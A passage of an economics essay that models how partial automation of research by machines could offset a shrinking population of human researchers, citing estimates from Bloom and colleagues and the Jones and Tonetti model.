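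Partial automation would help most if the population were stable. In the equation with machines, the result depends on the difference between β and k. If β is 3 and k is 2, a constant number of human researchers would raise technology to 4 times today's level after 300 years, compared with 2.15 times without the machines. If k is 2.8, they would raise it to 10.5 times. But if the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, technology reaches only 1.95 times today's level when k is 2, or 2.4 times when k is 2.8, because every advance still needs some people and there are fewer each year.

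These figures also include only help from machines beyond what researchers have already been getting. Scientists have had steadily better computers and instruments since the 1930s, and Bloom and colleagues counted spending on such equipment as part of research effort. Their estimate of 3 for β therefore measures how much harder research became despite those improvements. To make up for the end of population growth, machines would have to add more to research than they did in the twentieth century. Given what AI systems can already do, they seem likely to do so for at least the next few decades.

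It is harder to see how automation could remain partial for 300 years. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea makes further automation easier, so the economy moves towards eliminating its last weak links. Growth could stay ordinary for much longer if some essential tasks can never be automated, or if people choose not to automate them. For example, a law might require a human doctor to approve every new drug. The number of people available to do such essential tasks would then limit growth again.
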